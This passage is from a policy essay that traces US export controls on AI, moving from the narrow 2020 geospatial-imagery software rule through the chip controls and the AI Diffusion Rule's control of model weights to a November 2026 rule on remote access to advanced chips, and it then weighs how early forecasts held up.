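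The 2018 law better explains why BIS did not impose a broad control. It discourages unilateral controls on technology that is widely available abroad, and much of the AI in the notice was. For example, a control on all neural networks would have restricted American companies' unpublished work while Chinese developers kept downloading free libraries. But the law did not prevent BIS from imposing more controls on particular AI products, and BIS imposed one unilaterally in January 2020.

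The rule was so narrow partly because AI software is hard to define. Even though it listed four detailed features, companies could not tell what BIS meant by "rotational pattern". A rule on "computer vision" would have been far harder to interpret.

BIS's preference for multilateral action was another reason to keep the controls narrow. Pelter said that the new controls would have "specific technical parameters to facilitate adoption by the multilateral export control regimes". Under Wassenaar's criteria, which Wolf quoted, each item needs a "clear and objective specification", and members should leave out general commercial components. A general AI library could hardly have met those criteria. BIS imposed the imagery control before Wassenaar had considered it, but it intended to propose the control there, so it still needed a description that other governments could accept. Pelter's account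 is only indirect evidence about how this rule was drafted, because Pelter joined BIS in December 2019, when the text was nearly finished or already complete.

None of this explains why BIS controlled only one AI product. Lack of staff may be part of the reason. Hirschhorn told the Senate that BIS was "one deep", meaning that if the engineer who reviewed machine tools broke a leg, nobody could take over. The advisory committee on emerging technologies did not meet under its new mandate until May 2020, four months after the rule. Officials may also have examined other AI products and decided that existing controls were enough. Pelter said this could happen with any category in the notice, but did not say whether it had happened with AI.

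BIS could also restrict Chinese AI companies through the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods, software or technology. The licence requirement often covers items that anyone else could buy freely. In October 2019, three months before the imagery rule, BIS added 28 Chinese organisations to the list over the repression of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. Most were police bodies, but they also included the AI companies SenseTime, Megvii, Yitu and iFlytek. By September 2021 the list contained around 420 Chinese entities. Rafaelof thought the government had come to favour listing organisations over controlling technologies.

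BIS did not have to define AI to make the listings, since it only had to name the buyers. The listings also show that BIS was willing to act against prominent Chinese AI companies while it was still considering what software to control. But BIS gave human rights as its reason for the October 2019 listings, and Pelter described the Entity List as an additional tool, not as a substitute for technology controls. It was also a poor substitute, because listed companies could still download published software, and a Chinese AI company that was not on the list could usually buy the same American products without a licence.

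## What followed, from chip controls to model weights

For five years after the imagery rule, BIS added no other AI software to the control list. It instead controlled the chips that AI runs on and the machines that make those chips, and did not add controls on AI models until January 2025.

In May 2022, in a proposed rule on marine toxins, BIS stopped sorting technologies into "emerging" and "foundational", the terms of the 2018 debate, and began calling them all "Section 1758 technologies". A technology could fit both labels, and the choice made no legal difference because Section 1758 sets out the same procedure for each. The change spared BIS an argument over labels but did not add any AI to the control list.

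### Chips and the machines that make them

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule requiring a licence to send China advanced chips, computers containing them and some chipmaking equipment. The rule also restricted supplies for supercomputers and semiconductor production, according to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). BIS later explained its reasons in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It expected foreign militaries to use AI for planning, logistics, radar and electronic warfare, and security services to use it for mass surveillance.

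The chip entries had a numerical threshold, which Aitel had found lacking in the imagery rule. BIS measures a chip's "total processing performance" (TPP), roughly the number of operations it performs per second multiplied by the length of the numbers it works with. By 2025, any data-centre chip scoring 4,800 or more was in the strictest class. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip of the period, scores about 15,800.

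Nvidia responded to the 2022 rule by making slower chips for Chinese customers. In October 2023 BIS revised the technical limits and extended the controls to more countries. It also began requiring licences for exports to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country, wherever they took delivery. In December 2024 it extended the controls to more chip-making equipment and to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory AI chips depend on.

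### The control on model weights

BIS published the *Framework*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, on 15 January 2025, five days before President Biden left office. It created a new export classification, ECCN 4E091, for model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which largely determine its answers.

BIS chose the weights because they were the hardest part of a model to reproduce. Developers often published a model's architecture, or rivals could work it out, but training the weights of a leading model took thousands of advanced chips and several months. Anyone who stole the weights could skip the training. A thief could also remove the safeguards that stop a chatbot from helping with weapons, and could immediately send copies anywhere.

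The entry covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). BIS called training computation a "reasonable proxy" for a model's performance and said it would consider better measures if they appeared. It left smaller models alone because their weights were already stored around the world and foreign developers had comparable ones. There were three other limits on the control:

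- It excluded "open-weight" models, whose developers have published the weights, and versions of them that someone had trained a little further.
- It excluded closed models trained with fewer operations than a developer would need to match the best open-weight model.
- It did not restrict the use of a model through an app or an online interface, since the weights stay on the provider's computers.

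The second of these made the threshold movable. If a Chinese company had published a model that took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to match, American companies could have exported the weights of any closed model trained with fewer operations. BIS reasoned that nobody would steal a weaker model when a stronger one was freely available.

Exporters needed a licence for everything still covered, whatever the destination. BIS made an exception for companies based in 18 friendly places, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, if they met security conditions. It would review applications for most other destinations with a presumption of denial. The rule also covered weights trained abroad if the developer had used advanced chips subject to US controls.

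BIS was less strict about foreign employees than it had been in 2020. A company based in the United States or one of the 18 places did not need a licence to let its foreign staff work with the weights. The Internet Association had asked for such an exemption in 2019.

The rule's chip provisions affected far more buyers. BIS extended its licence requirement for the most advanced chips to the whole world, again with an exception for the 18 favoured countries, which did not include Poland, Switzerland or Israel. Most other countries would get a quota. Companies there could buy small quantities without a licence, and BIS would normally approve larger orders until the country reached its limit.

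Industry and US partners and allies protested, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The quotas gave both groups good reason to object, because American firms stood to lose sales and friendly governments were in a second tier. In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, BIS announced under President Trump that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The rule's text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months.

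### Licences for access, and the rule of November 2026

Policy then both tightened and loosened. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened the chip controls in January by replacing a presumption of denial for certain chips bound for China with case-by-case review.

In June, Commerce imposed a stricter control on two AI models than the Diffusion Rule had imposed on any model. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that on 12 June the department told the AI company Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide.

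The directive treated using a model as exporting it. BIS had long taken the opposite view, as the law firm Wiley explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In several advisory opinions, BIS had found no export when foreigners used software on an American server without receiving any code. It had also decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that renting out computing power was not subject to the EAR, so a Chinese company could rent chips in Malaysia that it was not allowed to buy.

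The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) narrowed this gap with an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule uses "Super Intelligence" or "SI" throughout because an executive order had told agencies to use the term in place of "artificial intelligence". The term does not mean that the systems are smarter than people, and an "advanced SI semiconductor" is an advanced AI chip.

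Exporters now need a licence to supply such chips to any overseas data centre that they know will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. A data centre that later takes on such customers must get a licence itself. BIS gave data centres that already had such customers 90 days to comply. It exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use to suggest products.

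"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. At 40 percent of their top speed, those chips would need roughly ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. The new control therefore takes effect at much less computing power than a company would need to train a model the Diffusion Rule would have covered.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS saw a high risk that buyers would pass them on. American-owned companies in those countries are exempt if the exporter files reports.

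The same rule formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule. It kept the worldwide reach of the controls on chips made abroad with US technology, but Morrison Foerster confirm that it deleted ECCN 4E091. No entry on the control list now covers model weights as such. Unpublished weights are still subject to the EAR's general restrictions on destinations, uses and buyers, and a specialised model could also fall under the entry for another controlled item. Commerce can also impose a requirement on one company by letter, as it did with Anthropic.

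### How the early forecasts fared

CSET had warned that restricting chips would push China to make its own, and had recommended restricting chip-making equipment first. BIS restricted both on the same day in 2022, so nobody has tested that sequence.

China did put more money into chips. In *AI Export Controls*, an article in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, Cremean (2025) describes billions of dollars of state investment in the sectors the United States had restricted. But the Chinese government had made chip self-sufficiency a priority well before 2022 and would probably have spent much of this money anyway. The controls made the effort more urgent and gave Chinese chipmakers customers who could no longer buy the best American products.

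The extent of substitution by late 2026 is harder to judge. A former director of SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, had predicted that the controls would slow China for "two to five years, not 10", and only four years had passed. The November 2026 rule is indirect evidence that Chinese companies still wanted more foreign computing power than they could get. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, names Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips. If Chinese chips had been as good, as plentiful and as cheap, there would have been little demand for such a service. Substitution could still have been extensive, since a company may rent Nvidia chips for its most demanding work and use Huawei's for the rest.

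The equipment controls were weaker at first than CSET had hoped, because the United States began alone. According to Cremean, Dutch and Japanese manufacturers sold China record quantities of machines while American manufacturers could not. The Dutch and Japanese governments later adopted similar controls, but by then SMIC and Huawei had stocked up, and they used the machines to make their own chips. The problem was foreseeable, since Matheny had noted in 2019 that American companies made less than half of the world's supply of such equipment.

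Some evidence suggests that the controls had more effect later. The November 2026 rule makes it harder for chip designers in restricted countries to have advanced chips made in foreign factories. BIS would have had less reason to issue it if Chinese factories could already meet the demand. But the rule is not a measure of what those factories produced, and Chinese designers might prefer foreign factories simply because they are better.

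The companies that commented on the 2018 notice had predicted that they would lose sales to foreign rivals under unilateral controls. The equipment makers' experience supports this prediction. Cremean also cites Federal Reserve Bank of New York research that found the affected American firms lost about $130 billion in market value after the October 2022 rule. That figure reflects investors' fears, and the lost sales could have been larger or smaller.

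### When one model does everything

CSET's advice on software has aged less well than its advice on hardware. Flynn's case for relying on existing rules assumed that each trained system did one narrow job, so officials could control a system trained to guide missiles, for example, as missile technology.

A general-purpose model can translate a letter, write a computer program and explain a chemical process with the same weights. This makes it hard to cover with export control lists, as Kolja Brockmann explains in a 2026 backgrounder for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). International rules generally cover software "specially designed or modified" for a controlled item, or technology "required" for the item to reach its controlled performance. A model that helps with missile design but was built for general use will usually meet neither test.

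The Diffusion Rule avoided this difficulty because it did not depend on what a model was for. The imagery rule had described four features of a product, whereas ECCN 4E091 used the number of operations performed in training. This also partly answered Matheny's doubt that anyone could write a workable definition of AI, since a developer knows how much computing power it has used. But it made the connection to danger less precise, because a small model trained on biological data might be more useful to a weapons maker than a much larger one trained on novels.

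Flynn's point that makers already guard their trained systems held up better, since BIS in 2025 controlled only weights that developers kept secret.

Open-weight models strengthen the case against further controls. A developer cannot take back weights once it has published them, and a US licence requirement has no effect on a Chinese company that publishes its own. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released r1, an open-weight model that appeared to match or surpass its American equivalents. A control on closed American models of the same quality would have burdened their makers without keeping much from China.

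Oddly, the Diffusion Rule would have let a company post its model weights online for everyone even if BIS had refused it permission to send them to a single data centre in India. BIS accepted this because it thought the benefits of open models outweighed their risks "for now", and because the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones. Someone who believes that a future open model could help terrorists build a biological weapon has a reason to control publication too, but such controls would raise a constitutional problem. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections anyway.

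The case for controlling software now depends mainly on how far the best closed models are ahead of the best open ones, because controlling secret weights achieves very little if open models are about as good.

### A lost chance or an avoided mistake

Cremean views BIS's restraint favourably. Cremean argues that most controls on AI software would not work, "which is why agencies operating under ECRA have declined to impose substantial software controls". The reasons given are largely those that CSET and the companies had given BIS in 2019. Cremean also approves of the imagery rule as a narrow control on something with far more military than civilian value.

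Cremean's argument about effectiveness is strong, but the claim about motive is an inference from the statute's three factors. BIS never gave that explanation for stopping at one AI product. Cremean treats the imagery control as still in force in 2025, although it appears to have lapsed in 2023. If the control was as valuable as the article suggests, the decision to let it expire needs explaining.

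The argument that Commerce missed an opportunity is stronger for a few more narrow controls than for a broad one. Brockmann, who was not writing about the American decision, suggests adding specific sensitive technologies, such as facial recognition, to international control lists. BIS could have proposed this in 2020. Facial recognition fell within the "computer vision" category of the 2018 notice, and Matheny had recommended controlling biometric tools for mass surveillance. Listing it would have limited what American companies could sell to repressive governments, but would have done less to hold back China, which already had its own facial recognition companies, SenseTime and Megvii.

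Because BIS chose a narrow rule, companies could share most unpublished AI code with foreign colleagues without a licence, and many foreign investors could buy small stakes in AI startups without the startups' technology being grounds for a CFIUS review. Nobody has measured how much valuable technology left the country in these ways.

Most of the later events had other causes. BIS justified the 2022 chip controls by citing military and surveillance uses of AI, and it could have imposed them whatever it had done about software. The Diffusion Rule was dropped after a change of president. The November 2026 rule was the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, according to Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of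 Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

A broad software control in 2020 would probably not have prevented DeepSeek's success. Google researchers had published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, and DeepSeek built on open-source work that was outside the EAR. But it needed chips from the United States, and it bought a stock of Nvidia's A100s before the October 2022 rule. It later said that its main obstacle was a shortage of computing power. Controlling chips in 2020 would have hurt DeepSeek more than controlling software.
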